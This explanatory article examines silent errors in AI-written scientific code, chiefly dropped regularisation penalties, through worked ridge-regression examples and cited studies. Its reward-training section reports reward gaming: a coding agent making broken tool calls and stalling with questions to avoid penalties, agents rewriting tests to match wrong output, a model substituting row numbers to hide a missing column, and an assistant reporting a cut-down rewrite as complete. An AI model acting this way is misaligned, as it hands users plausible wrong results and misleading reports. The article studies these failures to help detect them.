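# Silent errors in mathematical and scientific code written by AI assistants, and how to test for them

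## Background: regularisation, silent errors and how assistants write code

AI coding assistants use large language models to write and edit source code from requests in ordinary language. Scientists use them to fit statistical models, run simulations and process measurements. When the code has a fault, the program often stops with an error message and somebody repairs it. A silent error is a fault that lets the program keep running and produce a plausible but wrong result. For example, an assistant might leave out the regularisation term that a statistical model needs to discourage large parameter values.

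### Objectives, gradients and penalties

Fitting a model means choosing its parameters so that its predictions come close to the data. In linear regression the prediction is a weighted sum of measured features, and the parameters are the weights. A fitting program expresses "close" as a single number, the objective, and looks for the weights that make it smallest. Ridge regression is a standard penalised form of linear regression. With n observations, a table of features X, measured outcomes y and weights w, its objective is

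L(w) = (1/2n) ‖y − Xw‖² + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

The left-hand term is half the average squared misfit. The right-hand term, the penalty, is half the penalty strength λ (lambda) times the sum of the squared weights.

The gradient of the objective is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the objective rises when that weight increases slightly and the others stay where they are. For ridge regression,

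∇L(w) = (1/n) Xᵀ(Xw − y) + λw

At the minimum, every entry of the gradient is zero. Many programs get there by taking small steps against the gradient, and the λw term pulls each weight a little towards zero at every step. In some programs the gradient is separate, hand-written code, so the penalty has to appear in both the objective and the gradient. Other programs derive the gradient from the objective automatically, so a penalty missing from the objective is missing from the gradient too. If both lack it, the program fits ordinary least squares, which is a valid method in its own right, and usually runs without reporting an error.

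A penalty on large weights helps to stabilise the fit when two features carry nearly the same information. Suppose two columns of X are almost identical. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then give almost the same predictions as weights of 3 and −2, because both pairs add up to 1, and a little noise in y can switch the fit from one pair to the other. The penalty favours the first pair, whose squares add up to 0.5 rather than 13. More generally, least squares has to invert the matrix XᵀX, which has eigenvalues close to zero when features overlap. The penalty adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue, which moves them away from zero (Hastie, 2020, *Ridge Regularization*).

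On real measurements the effect is large. Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, used the objective above to predict the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting, from 81 features of its chemical composition. They repeated the unpenalised fit on 500 resampled data sets of 810 materials each, and many weights varied by as much as their own average size or more. With 16,200 materials the weights settled down, but the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic mass, which are nearly interchangeable, still had weights of opposite sign. The predictions of that larger fit looked healthy all the same. R², the share of the variation that the model accounts for, was 0.738 on the training data and 0.735 on fresh data. A penalty of λ = 0.1 removed most of the swings even in the small samples. Somebody who judges such a fit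 by its predictions will hardly notice a missing penalty, while somebody who reads the weights as physics may draw a false conclusion. (Penalised weights need care too: Sharma and colleagues warn that they can change a good deal with λ while the predictions barely move.)

The other reason is overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its training data and so predicts new data badly. Hastie simulated a case with 100 observations and 54 weights. The unpenalised weights were "wild but unbiased", meaning right on average over many data sets but far off in any one of them. A suitable penalty gave better predictions. In the superconductor data, which had ten observations for every feature, the overfitting was slight. The damage to predictions therefore depends heavily on the amount of data per weight, and a missing penalty is hardest to notice when data are plentiful.

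A squared penalty is also equivalent to a Gaussian prior, that is, a bell-shaped assumption about the weights made before seeing the data. If the noise has variance σ² and each weight has a prior with mean zero and variance τ², then

−log p(w | y) = ‖y − Xw‖²/2σ² + ‖w‖²/2τ² + constant = (n/σ²) L(w) + constant, where λ = σ²/(nτ²)

Minimising the objective therefore finds the most probable weights under that prior. *Bayesian Regularization* (2019) gives the same relation, with the penalty strength inversely proportional to the prior variance. Deleting the penalty changes a scientific assumption, even if a programmer thinks of the penalty as a numerical convenience. It amounts to making τ infinite, which treats a weight of a million as being as plausible beforehand as a weight of one.

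### Crashes, silent errors and omissions

In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) distinguish crashes from silent bugs in the shared code on which neural networks run. A crash appears as an exception, a memory error or a hang, all of which generic tools can detect. A silent bug produces a wrong output or gradient without any such signal. They found 31 silent bugs in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, and 74% of them had persisted for more than three years.

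Scientists meet the same problem in single calculations. Lei (2026), in *FUSION*, describes an assistant preparing an input file for FRESCO, an established nuclear-reaction program, to calculate how neutrons scatter off zirconium-90. FRESCO computes the radius from the masses of both the projectile and the target, but the physical model uses only the target's mass. Unless the input file turns off the projectile term, every radius is 22% too large, and the program still prints a smooth curve with no warning. In Lei's recorded session, an agent with written instructions for FRESCO caught this error.

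An omission is a silent error in which the code lacks a required term, step or condition. When a line is wrong, a careful reader can point to it. For example, Hastie writes the ridge objective without the factor 1/2n, so his λ is n times the λ used above. If an assistant copied λ = 0.1 into code that follows his convention, the penalty would be 810 times too weak with 810 observations. If the code instead leaves out the penalty altogether, every line may be correct, and the reader has to remember what should be there.

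*PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix. Its categories cover missing branches, missing initialisation and parameters that never get passed on, as well as wrong arguments and rules in the wrong order. The lost penalty closely fits the category for documented options that exist in the interface but have no working code behind them, so that the program silently ignores the request. For example, a fitting function might accept a value of λ and never use it.

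Omitted code is also hard to find with debugging tools. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016) surveys methods that rank the lines of a program by how closely their execution correlates with failing tests. These methods generally have trouble locating omissions because no test can execute a line that does not exist. Omissions are also common, and 30% of the bugs in one collection of real bugs that the survey cites involved them. Marick's *Faults of Omission* (2000) extends the idea of omitted code to omissions in designs and requirements. For example, a program can lack a penalty because nobody included it in the request.

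*Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (2026) describes a computer search for large codes, which are sets of words chosen to differ from one another. The search had several defects, none of which raised an error. It reported that 112 words was the best result over all the symmetry groups, but a size limit had skipped 15 of 60 cases, and the program could not express some other symmetries, including one that later yielded a code of 116 words. The results file recorded where the solver had not finished proving its answer, but the summary, which the human collaborator read, left this out. Three mathematically equivalent cases, which should have had the same answer, came out at 100, 92 and 8, when the true value is at least 120.

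### Why scientific code often has no test oracle

A test compares a program's output with an expected answer, and software engineers call the source of that answer a test oracle. An oracle is easy to find for a payroll program, because a clerk can work out one employee's pay by hand. It is often harder to find for a scientific program, because people run the program to get an answer they do not already know.

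Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, reviewed 62 studies from before 2013 and found this difficulty in several forms. Sometimes testers have only approximate solutions to compare with. Some models have no single correct output for a given input, so an expert has to judge the result. Even with a reference value, it is hard to choose how much numerical difference to tolerate, and rounding errors can mask a fault. The studies are old, but most of these difficulties come from the science, so a better programming tool does not remove them. *Challenges for Verifying and Validating Scientific Software in Computational Materials Science* (2019) makes the same point about programs that explore large numbers of hypothetical materials, where nobody can predict the results.

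Without an oracle, people judge a result by whether it looks reasonable, which can badly mislead them. Kanewala and Bieman cite an experiment in which several programs written for geoscientists gave reasonable yet essentially different results. They also cite scientists who believed they had to change their physical model, but later found that small faults in the code had caused the trouble.

Testers can build oracles, but usually for one case at a time. Zhang and colleagues distinguish nine types of silent bug. Only one of these, the wrong gradient, has a fully general oracle, because a tester can compare the gradient with a numerical estimate.

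The gap matters more now that agents do research work, because their methods come from software engineering, where oracles are better. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that coding agents are usually evaluated on repairing real programs, with hidden tests that can reject a plausible but wrong repair. A research experiment "has no such oracle". If an agent tries to reproduce a published result and its faulty program produces a figure that happens to be close to the published one, the attempt can count as a success.

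### How an assistant writes code

In the simplest arrangement, a user types a request into a chat window and copies out the code. *Coding with AI*, a 2025 chapter of the textbook *Better Code, Better Science*, describes giving ChatGPT the same request for a multiple linear regression function in two separate conversations. Both functions run, but only one adds the column of ones that gives the model an intercept, the constant part of a prediction. The other gives wrong results unless the user's data already contain that column. ChatGPT was using GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best models, so the example is weak evidence of how often this happens today.

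A coding agent is a language model that can run code, read the output and revise its work before submitting it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. A program around the model assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the working environment. The model responds with either a message to the user or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists files or runs a script. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This loop may repeat hundreds of times, and it ends when the model responds with a message instead of a tool request.

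Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle for its agent as gathering context, taking action and verifying results. When asked to fix failing tests, for example, the agent runs them, reads the errors, searches for the relevant files, edits them and runs the tests again.

In an ordinary turn, the cycle ends when the model itself judges that the task is complete, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*. Anthropic's *Best practices* says that "Claude stops when the work looks done" and advises users to supply a check with a clear pass or fail, such as a set of tests, so that the agent keeps working until the check passes. Users can also set a goal that a separate model evaluates after each turn.

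If an agent writes a ridge regression but leaves out the penalty, the optimiser still converges and the script still prints weights and a training error. That error is no higher than the correct program's, and normally a little lower, because the penalty deliberately reduces the fit to the training data. Nothing in the output gives the agent a reason to revise the code. A test suite helps only if at least one of its tests fails when the penalty is missing.

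In long sessions, agents replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. For example, the summary could omit an instruction, given once at the start, to penalise the weights with λ = 0.1.

### Recall and the false-positive rate

A colleague or a second AI model may still catch the fault by reading the code. Measuring how well a reviewer does this requires both recall, the share of faulty items flagged, and the false-positive rate, the share of correct items flagged.

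Suppose 20 of 100 programs are missing a term and the other 80 are correct. A reviewer who flags 15 of the 20 faulty programs and 8 of the 80 correct ones has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Both measures are needed, because a reviewer who flags every program scores 100% on both, and one who flags none scores 0% on both.

Anthropic warns that an AI reviewer told to look for gaps tends to report some even when the code is sound. The share of alarms that are false also grows as faults get rarer. If only 20 programs in 1,000 are faulty, a reviewer with 75% recall and a 10% false-positive rate raises 15 true alarms and 98 false ones, and a busy scientist may soon stop reading them.

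### Three explanations

There are three main explanations for why an assistant would leave out a term that the method requires. The first is that training rewards code that runs and passes tests, and such code can still compute the wrong quantity. The second is that the specification (the request, the paper, the documentation and the existing code) leaves the term open, so the assistant has to fill the gap, as it did with the intercept. The third is that the omissions are ordinary errors, like those human programmers make, and are becoming rarer as models improve.

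All three explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions. If training is the cause, even strong models may keep dropping terms that no test checks. If the specification is the cause, stating the term explicitly should prevent most omissions, whichever model writes the code. If these are ordinary errors, newer generations of models should make fewer of them on the same requests.

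## What changes when a penalty is removed: a worked example

The example in this section is constructed, with numbers small enough to check by hand. It has two features that carry nearly the same information, like the two averages of atomic mass in the superconductor data. Both features and the outcome have mean zero. The ridge objective depends on the data only through a few averages, so the raw measurements are unnecessary:

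XᵀX/n = [[1, 0.99], [0.99, 1]],  Xᵀy/n = (1.00, 0.98),  yᵀy/n = 1.25,  λ = 0.1

The 0.99 is the correlation between the two features.

### The fit with and without the penalty

At the minimum of the objective the gradient is zero, which gives one equation for each weight:

1.10 w₁ + 0.99 w₂ = 1.00
0.99 w₁ + 1.10 w₂ = 0.98

Adding the equations gives 2.09 (w₁ + w₂) = 1.98, and subtracting them gives 0.11 (w₁ − w₂) = 0.02. The weights therefore add up to 0.947 and differ by 0.182, so w is about (0.56, 0.38).

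Without the penalty, each 1.10 becomes 1.00. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives 1.99 (w₁ + w₂) = 1.98 and 0.01 (w₁ − w₂) = 0.02. The weights still add up to almost the same number, 0.995, but they now differ by 2.00, so w is about (1.50, −0.50). The multipliers 1.99 and 0.01 are the eigenvalues of XᵀX/n. The penalty adds 0.1 to each, which raises 1.99 by only about 5% but makes 0.01 eleven times as large.

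| | With the penalty | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.56, 0.38) | (1.50, −0.50) |
| Mean squared error on the training data | 0.264 | 0.245 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.47 | 2.49 |
| Full objective, penalty included | 0.155 | 0.247 |
| Prediction at x = (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Prediction at x = (1, −1) | 0.18 | 2.00 |

Removing the penalty lowers the training error by 7%, so anyone who compares the two versions by training error will prefer the faulty one. The full objective, which includes the penalty, is 59% higher at the faulty weights, but the faulty program no longer computes it.

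The two fits nearly agree at (1, 1), where the features are equal, but differ by a factor of eleven at (1, −1), where they have opposite signs. The gap between the features has a standard deviation of 0.14 in these data, so the gap of 2 at the second point is 14 standard deviations out. On the training data, the two sets of predictions typically differ by 0.14, for an outcome whose typical size is 1.12. Testing on fresh data from the same source would therefore reveal little. The error matters when somebody applies the model to data where the features differ widely, or reads the −0.50 as evidence that the second feature lowers the outcome.

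The unpenalised weights are also more sensitive to small changes in the data. If the 0.98 in Xᵀy/n were 0.99, they would move from (1.50, −0.50) to (1.00, 0.00), and the second feature would seem to have no effect. The penalised weights would move only from (0.56, 0.38) to (0.52, 0.43).

### What the edit looks like

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy up this function, which uses the numerical library NumPy:

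```python
def fit_ridge(X, y, lam=0.1):
    n, p = X.shape
    A = X.T @ X / n + lam * np.eye(p)
    return np.linalg.solve(A, X.T @ y / n)
```

The assistant returns this:

```python
def fit_ridge(X, y, lam=0.1):
    return np.linalg.lstsq(X, y, rcond=None)[0]
```

The new version drops `lam * np.eye(p)`, the term that applied the penalty. The switch to `lstsq` is otherwise reasonable, because it solves the least-squares problem without forming XᵀX, a step that magnifies rounding errors. The new version is also shorter, and the function keeps its name, its arguments and the shape of its result, so the code that calls it still runs.

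The program produces no error message, warning, missing value, convergence failure, worse training error or absurdly large weight, which are the signs a reader who suspects a fault would probably look for. Weights of 1.50 and −0.50 look ordinary unless the reader knows roughly what to expect. If the assistant had kept `solve` and deleted only the penalty, the program would tend to stop with an error when two columns were exactly identical. In that case `lstsq` returns the smallest weights that fit, without an error.

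Two signs of the missing penalty remain. The function body no longer uses the argument `lam`, which some code-checking tools can flag. Changing `lam` from 0.1 to 100 also has no effect on the weights, which an invariant test can detect.

### When removal does little and when it does a lot

The correlation between the features causes most of the harm in the example. If it were zero and everything else stayed the same, the weights would be (0.91, 0.89) with the penalty and (1.00, 0.98) without it. Removing the penalty would then make each weight 10% larger without changing its sign.

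A penalty may also be too weak to matter. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes ten handwritten-digit classifiers trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The researchers estimated the ridge penalty that best approximated dropout's effect, then retrained the networks with that penalty instead. The penalty strengths were around 10⁻⁹. Median test accuracy was 97.85% with the penalty and 97.86% with no penalty, so nobody could have detected its removal by comparing accuracy.

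If λ stays at 0.1 in the objective used here, collecting more data makes each fit steadier but does not bring the penalised and unpenalised fits together, because the misfit is an average and the penalty's weight relative to it does not shrink. The fits do converge if λ stands for a fixed prior, since λ = σ²/(nτ²) then shrinks as n grows. For example, if λ = 0.1 is right for 100 observations, the same prior gives λ = 0.001 for 10,000. The penalised weights are then (1.41, −0.41), close to the unpenalised (1.50, −0.50).

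In large neural networks, weakening the penalty can even improve the score that people watch. Thomas (2026), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32f*, trained a small language model with three settings of weight decay, which is closely related to the ridge penalty and shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The test loss, where lower is better, was 3.643 with a decay of 0.01, 3.692 with the usual 0.1 and 3.814 with 0.337. These were single runs, so the difference between the first two may be partly luck, but an assistant that accidentally cut the decay from 0.1 to 0.01 would have appeared to improve the model. The harm may appear only when the model is trained further. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, argue that people tune such settings for the base model's loss and overlook how well it adapts to further training. The Kempner Institute's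 summary of that work, *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, reports that larger weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss.

Without a penalty, the loss in logistic regression has no minimum when the data are separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the features divides the two classes perfectly. For a single feature x with weight w, the model predicts that the probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Suppose x is always −1 or 1, and every observation with x = −1 belongs to class 0 and every observation with x = 1 belongs to class 1. The average loss is then log(1 + e^(−w)), and its slope is −1/(1 + e^w). The slope is negative for every w, so increasing the weight always lowers the loss.

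With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the best weight is 1.63, and the model gives each observation an 84% probability of belonging to its true class. Without the penalty, gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches a weight of about 6.9 after 1,000 steps and 13.8 after a million, by which time the probability is 99.9999%. The reported weight depends on when the program stops. Accuracy is 100% with or without the penalty, so a user who checks only accuracy will not notice that the probabilities have become meaningless.

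### How an edit loses a penalty

No published report appears to document an AI assistant dropping a penalty from a working model. The nearest case is in *r2py* (Cai and Li, 2026), which used language-model agents to translate statistical packages from R into Python. In a package that fits decision trees, the translated code computed a default setting as 21 where R computes 20. The setting affects how a tree grows, but the two versions differed only in trees that reached a group of exactly twenty observations, and the resulting difference in error estimates looked like rounding. Agents missed the fault when they compared the code with the original and ran it on realistic tasks. It was found only when the package's own historical tests were translated and run.

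Research code in general sometimes has errors in its objective. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code, and 24% of them concerned the loss, the function that training minimises. In 12 of the 92, the code omitted a step that the paper described. *ReproBridge* (2026) describes an audit of 36 machine learning papers, in which AI agents recorded 41 contradictions between the paper's objective and the code's, across 22 papers. In one case, the code squared a distance that the paper did not, which changes the gradient. The audit did not measure how much such contradictions affected the results. Neither collection separates code written by people from code written with AI, so they show where faults occur but not how often assistants cause them.

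The table shows seven kinds of edit to the ridge example, assuming 100 observations where the number matters. In the code, `r` stands for the errors y − Xw, and the correct line is `loss = 0.5 * np.mean(r**2) + 0.5 * lam * (w @ w)`. `Ridge` comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for statistical learning, and `AdamW` comes from PyTorch.

| Edit | Code afterwards | Weights (correct: 0.56, 0.38) |
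|---|---|---|
| Left out of a rewrite | `loss = 0.5 * np.mean(r**2)` | (1.50, −0.50) |
| Computed but never added | `pen = 0.5 * lam * (w @ w); loss = 0.5 * np.mean(r**2)` | (1.50, −0.50) |
| Kept in the loss, missing from the gradient | `grad = -X.T @ r / n` | (1.50, −0.50) |
| Sum changed to a mean, old λ of 10 kept | `loss = 0.5 * np.mean(r**2) + 0.5 * 10 * (w @ w)` | (0.08, 0.08) |
| Moved into AdamW's weight decay | `opt = torch.optim.AdamW([w], lr=1e-3, weight_decay=0.1)` | close to (1.50, −0.50) |
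| Switched to a library with another convention | `w = Ridge(alpha=0.1).fit(X, y).coef_` | (1.41, −0.41) |
| Log-prior dropped from a Bayesian model | `log_post = log_lik(w)` | (1.50, −0.50) at the peak |

An assistant can drop a penalty when it rewrites a whole file, because it has to reproduce every term, including those unrelated to the request. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes a coding assistant that had to combine two published methods in one training script. The run hit time limits with 1% of the training steps done, and the assistant rewrote the script around a simpler and more familiar method. This removed much more than one penalty, but the assistant announced its new strategy. A user's complaint, *Google AI Studio's Build mode seems to be behaving incorrectly*, describes a less obvious loss. The user asked for a clean-up of about 1,600 lines without any change in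 behaviour, and got back 400 to 500 lines with features missing and a report that the task was complete. This is one person's account, but the request is very common.

When the penalty is **computed but never added**, a search of the file for `lam` still finds a correct formula, which can reassure a reader who does not trace where the result goes. Baumgärtner and Gurevych give a real example from outside regularisation. A paper defined a model's confidence as the average of several scores, but the code computed that average and then passed on the maximum. In another of their examples, the code adds a penalty but applies it to values of the wrong sign. The paper penalises negative values of a quantity ξ through min(ξ, 0)², while the code computes max(ξ, 0)². A violation of −0.3 should receive a penalty of 0.09 but receives none, while a harmless +0.3 is penalised by 0.09.

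**Penalty missing from the gradient.** The program now reports the penalised loss but follows the gradient of the unpenalised loss. If it starts from zero weights and takes small steps, the reported loss falls from 0.625 to about 0.156, then climbs to 0.247 as the weights move towards the unpenalised answer. The rise is noticeable only if someone prints the loss and lets the run continue. If the program stops as soon as the loss rises, it will end with weights near (0.5, 0.5), which happens to be fairly close to the correct answer. A gradient check compares the loss and gradient functions directly.

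**A sum becomes a mean.** With 100 observations, code that sums the squared errors needs λ = 10 to match code that averages them with λ = 0.1. Changing `sum` to `mean` without changing λ therefore makes the penalty 100 times too strong. This is the easiest fault in the table to see, because both weights shrink to 0.08 and the training error rises from 0.264 to 0.950. The reverse edit, changing `mean` to `sum` while keeping λ = 0.1, is much harder to notice. It makes the penalty 100 times too weak, which gives weights of (1.41, −0.41) and lowers the training error to 0.245.

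Established libraries differ on this point too. Livezey (2019), in *Difference in normalization between Lasso and LogisticRegression + L1*, pointed out that scikit-learn averages the loss over the observations in Lasso but sums it in LogisticRegression. Duplicating every row of a data set leaves the average unchanged but doubles the sum, so in LogisticRegression the same penalty setting has less effect relative to the loss as the data grow. One reply on the mailing list favoured better documentation and called changing the default dangerous.

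A penalty removed from the loss may have been moved into the weight decay of Adam, a popular optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) distinguishes two ways of combining Adam with a penalty. In the L2 version, the penalty's gradient λw is added to the loss's gradient before the division. In the decoupled version, called AdamW, the optimiser divides only the loss's gradient and then shrinks the weights separately.

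For plain gradient descent, the two versions are the same once λ is adjusted for the step size. For Adam, Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of λ makes them the same. Suppose two weights are equal in size, but one has gradients around 10 and the other has gradients around 0.1. The L2 version pulls the weight with the smaller gradients towards zero about 100 times as hard as the other, provided the penalty is small compared with both gradients. AdamW shrinks both at the same rate.

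Suppose that, in the ridge example, AdamW computes each gradient from all the data and the step size gradually falls to zero. Near the end, AdamW divides a steady gradient by its own size, which gives a value close to 1 or −1 however small the gradient is. The decay term is at most 0.1 × 1.50 = 0.15, so it cannot balance the scaled gradient until the gradient of the loss has practically vanished, which happens at the unpenalised solution. The fit is therefore almost the same as with no penalty, even though the code still contains `weight_decay=0.1`.

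Small random batches make the gradients noisy, so the decay does have an effect. Loshchilov and Hutter analysed a simplified case with fixed divisors, where the decay acts as a penalty whose strength for each weight is proportional to that weight's divisor. In the ridge example, batches of 25 observations would give divisors of roughly 0.1, so a decay of 0.1 would act like a λ of about 0.01. Larger batches would make the gradients less noisy and the penalty weaker.

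An assistant may have good reasons to prefer AdamW for a neural network. In Loshchilov and Hutter's image classification experiments, it reduced test error by 15% relative to Adam with an L2 penalty. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) attributes the advantage to more balanced learning across a network's weights, and *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) proposes a further change that makes the decay coefficient fall in proportion to the step size. But if the specification asks for a ridge penalty, the edit replaces it with something else.

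The names and conventions make this mistake easy. Loshchilov and Hutter noted that common libraries called the L2 version "weight decay", and in PyTorch the argument `weight_decay` means an L2 penalty in `Adam` by default and decoupled decay in `AdamW`. PyTorch also multiplies the decay by the step size, as Thomas explains, while Loshchilov and Hutter's formula does not. With a step size of 0.001, copying their coefficient into PyTorch makes the decay 1,000 times too weak. Passing all of a model's parameters to the optimiser also decays the intercepts, which many methods leave unpenalised.

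scikit-learn's `Ridge` adds up the squared errors, so `alpha=0.1` with 100 observations corresponds to λ = 0.001, and the correct setting is `alpha=10`. Logistic regression is riskier because its penalty may not appear in the code. According to the documentation for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, regularisation is on by default. The argument `C` sets its strength and defaults to 1.0, with a smaller `C` giving a stronger penalty. Someone who writes `LogisticRegression().fit(X, y)` therefore gets a penalty without specifying one. If an assistant then moves the analysis to statsmodels, a Python library whose standard logistic model has no penalty, the penalty disappears even though nobody has deleted a line about it.

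In the programming forum question *logit estimator in statsmodels and sklearn*, elz compared the two libraries on data whose second feature was exactly twice the first. The default method in statsmodels stopped with an error, while scikit-learn returned weights without a warning, even with its penalty set extremely low. Removing a penalty can therefore cause a crash when features are perfectly correlated, but the 0.99 correlation in the ridge example is not enough to cause one.

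An assistant can also make the opposite mistake of adding a penalty to a model that was meant to have none. Version 1.8 of scikit-learn deprecated `penalty=None`, and version 1.10 will remove it. The replacement is `C=np.inf`. If an assistant updating old code deletes the old argument without adding the new one, scikit-learn applies its default penalty.

**A dropped log-prior.** Bayesian code often adds the log-likelihood, which measures the fit to the data, to the log-prior. Dropping a Gaussian prior removes the ridge penalty and also changes the reported uncertainty. In the ridge example, with the noise level known, the standard deviation of w₁ − w₂ becomes 3.3 times as large (the square root of 0.11/0.01), while that of w₁ + w₂ grows by only 2%. The consequences are worse for separable logistic data, because without a prior the probabilities of the possible weights no longer add up to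 a finite total. A sampling program may still return numbers even though there is no valid distribution to sample from.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration, Not Compilation*, asked language models to write Bayesian programs from short neutral descriptions. Depending on the model, 15–47% of the programs that ran were statistically wrong. Basic tests, which checked that a program ran and returned finite numbers of the right shape, caught none of them. The faults were mainly unsuitable assumptions about the data, such as using a bell curve for measurements with extreme outliers, so the figures do not measure how often an assistant forgets a prior. But a program missing its prior would also pass these tests if its samples were finite.

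## The view that training rewards code that runs over code that is right

The first of the three explanations is that developers train coding models partly by running the models' code and rewarding what passes the tests. If no test depends on the penalty, code that omits it earns the same reward.

### How the reward treats a wrong answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For code, the score usually comes from tests. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen team, calls tests a "reliable and scalable learning signal". The team used its own models, not human annotators, to propose several tests for each of these tasks, and kept the tests that won a majority vote. If most of the models overlook a penalty when writing tests, the vote will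 not correct the omission.

*Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the code editor company Cursor, describes another source of training tasks. An agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model being trained has to reimplement it, and the reward depends on whether the program's tests pass. If the feature is a ridge regression and the tests check only that the function returns finite weights of the right shape, a version that omits the penalty would get the full reward.

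Other rewards come from users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor trained its autocomplete model using a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Whether the code is right affects the expected reward only by changing p. If users accepted 30% of suggestions that visibly fail and 60% of those that run but compute the wrong thing, the expected rewards would be 0.05 and 0.35.

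Cursor also trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that real users are harder to fool than a simulated task, because a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas a user with work to do will complain. This is a good reply when the user can see the fault, but two of the measures Cursor reports are whether an edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Code with a missing penalty that nobody notices does well on both.

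The effect on silent errors depends on what else the model could have written. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at a task, of which four are correct, four pass the tests but compute the wrong thing, and eight crash. Passing scores 1 and failing scores 0. A common training method subtracts the group's average score, here 0.5, from each attempt's score, so the correct and the silently wrong attempts both get +0.5 and the crashes get −0.5. Training on these values makes crashes rarer without favouring wrong code over right code.

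Suppose the task is impossible, so no attempt can be correct. If four attempts hide the problem and twelve stop with an error, the average reward is 0.25. The four score 0.75 above the average and the twelve score 0.25 below it, so training pushes the model directly towards silent errors.

A correct ridge fit is about as easy to write as a faulty one that omits the penalty, so a reward that ignores the penalty does not favor leaving it out. A badly chosen test, however, can favor the faulty version. In the worked example, the mean squared error on the training data was 0.264 with the penalty and 0.245 without it, so a test that required an error below 0.25 would reward only the faulty program.

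Developers have seen models exploit gaps of this kind. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor had to change the reward to stop editing rates from collapsing. When asked to rewrite a deleted feature, Composer 2.5 recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file. Agents have also changed a test to match wrong output. These cases are evidence for the general mechanism, though none involves a wrong scientific result.

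### Twiss's impossible repair

*AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, a January 2026 article in IEEE Spectrum, describes a test by Jamie Twiss, who runs Carrington Labs, a company that builds credit-risk models for lenders. The test used a short Python program that loads a table and creates a new column by adding 1 to a column called `index_value`. The table has no such column, so Python stops with an error that names it. Twiss sent the error message to nine versions of ChatGPT, mainly variants of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and asked for a fix as finished code, without commentary. No change to the code can supply the missing data, so the best answer was to say that the column was missing or to help the user find that out.

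Twiss ran ten trials for each model. GPT-4 ignored the ban on commentary three times and explained that the column was probably missing. Six times it added code to report the missing column, and once it repeated the original program. In nine trials, GPT-4.1 printed a list of the table's columns, with a comment suggesting that the user check it. GPT-5's code ran in all ten trials because it added 1 to the row number, which every table has. In a table of three rows, numbered from 0, the new column would contain 1, 2 and 3, whatever the missing measurements were. Anthropic's Claude models showed a similar trend, with newer versions sometimes solving the problem and sometimes hiding it.

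Twiss's educated guess is that companies began to train on users' reactions, and that growing numbers of inexperienced users accepted whatever ran. This fits the arithmetic for impossible tasks well, but GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in much more than its reward, so comparing them cannot identify the cause. The test used one small problem, and OpenAI has since replaced the models. The test also demanded only code, which removed the natural way to report a difficulty.

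The column name is also ambiguous, because `index_value` could plausibly mean the table's index, which GPT-5 used. On that reading, GPT-5 made a bad guess about an unclear specification, and its ten identical answers show only that it guessed consistently. A column called `blood_pressure` would have made the test less ambiguous.

### Default values after a caught error

Many programs contain a more general version of GPT-5's repair. When a Python operation fails, it raises an exception, which stops the program unless other code catches it. That code can report the problem or substitute a default value and let the program continue. The AI researcher Karpathy (2025) complained that reinforcement learning had left models "mortally terrified of exceptions" and called for better rewards. He also wrote that he did not know what the laboratories were doing, so his post is better evidence that models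 have this habit than that reinforcement learning causes it.

Suppose four thermometers read 20.1, 19.9, 20.0 and 20.2 degrees and a fifth fails. If the code catches the error and returns 0, the average falls from 20.05 to 16.04, which somebody may notice. If it returns a "typical" value of 20 instead, the average is 20.04, which looks normal even though only four thermometers gave readings.

A default can also remove a penalty:

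```python
try:
    lam = settings["ridge_penalty"]
except KeyError:
    lam = 0.0
```

If the settings file calls this entry `penalty`, the lookup fails and the program fits the model with λ = 0, even though the line that applies the penalty is correct. Without the `try` block, the program would stop with an error identifying the missing setting.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working agent system, describes an automated tool that added a line to eight scripts but left out the import the line needed. A guard caught the resulting error in each script, and all eight skipped their new validation step while every test and syntax check passed. In the same system, 67 checks did nothing for months because the program looked for their code under the wrong field name. The developers found out only when they sabotaged the system to test a new check and the check still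 passed.

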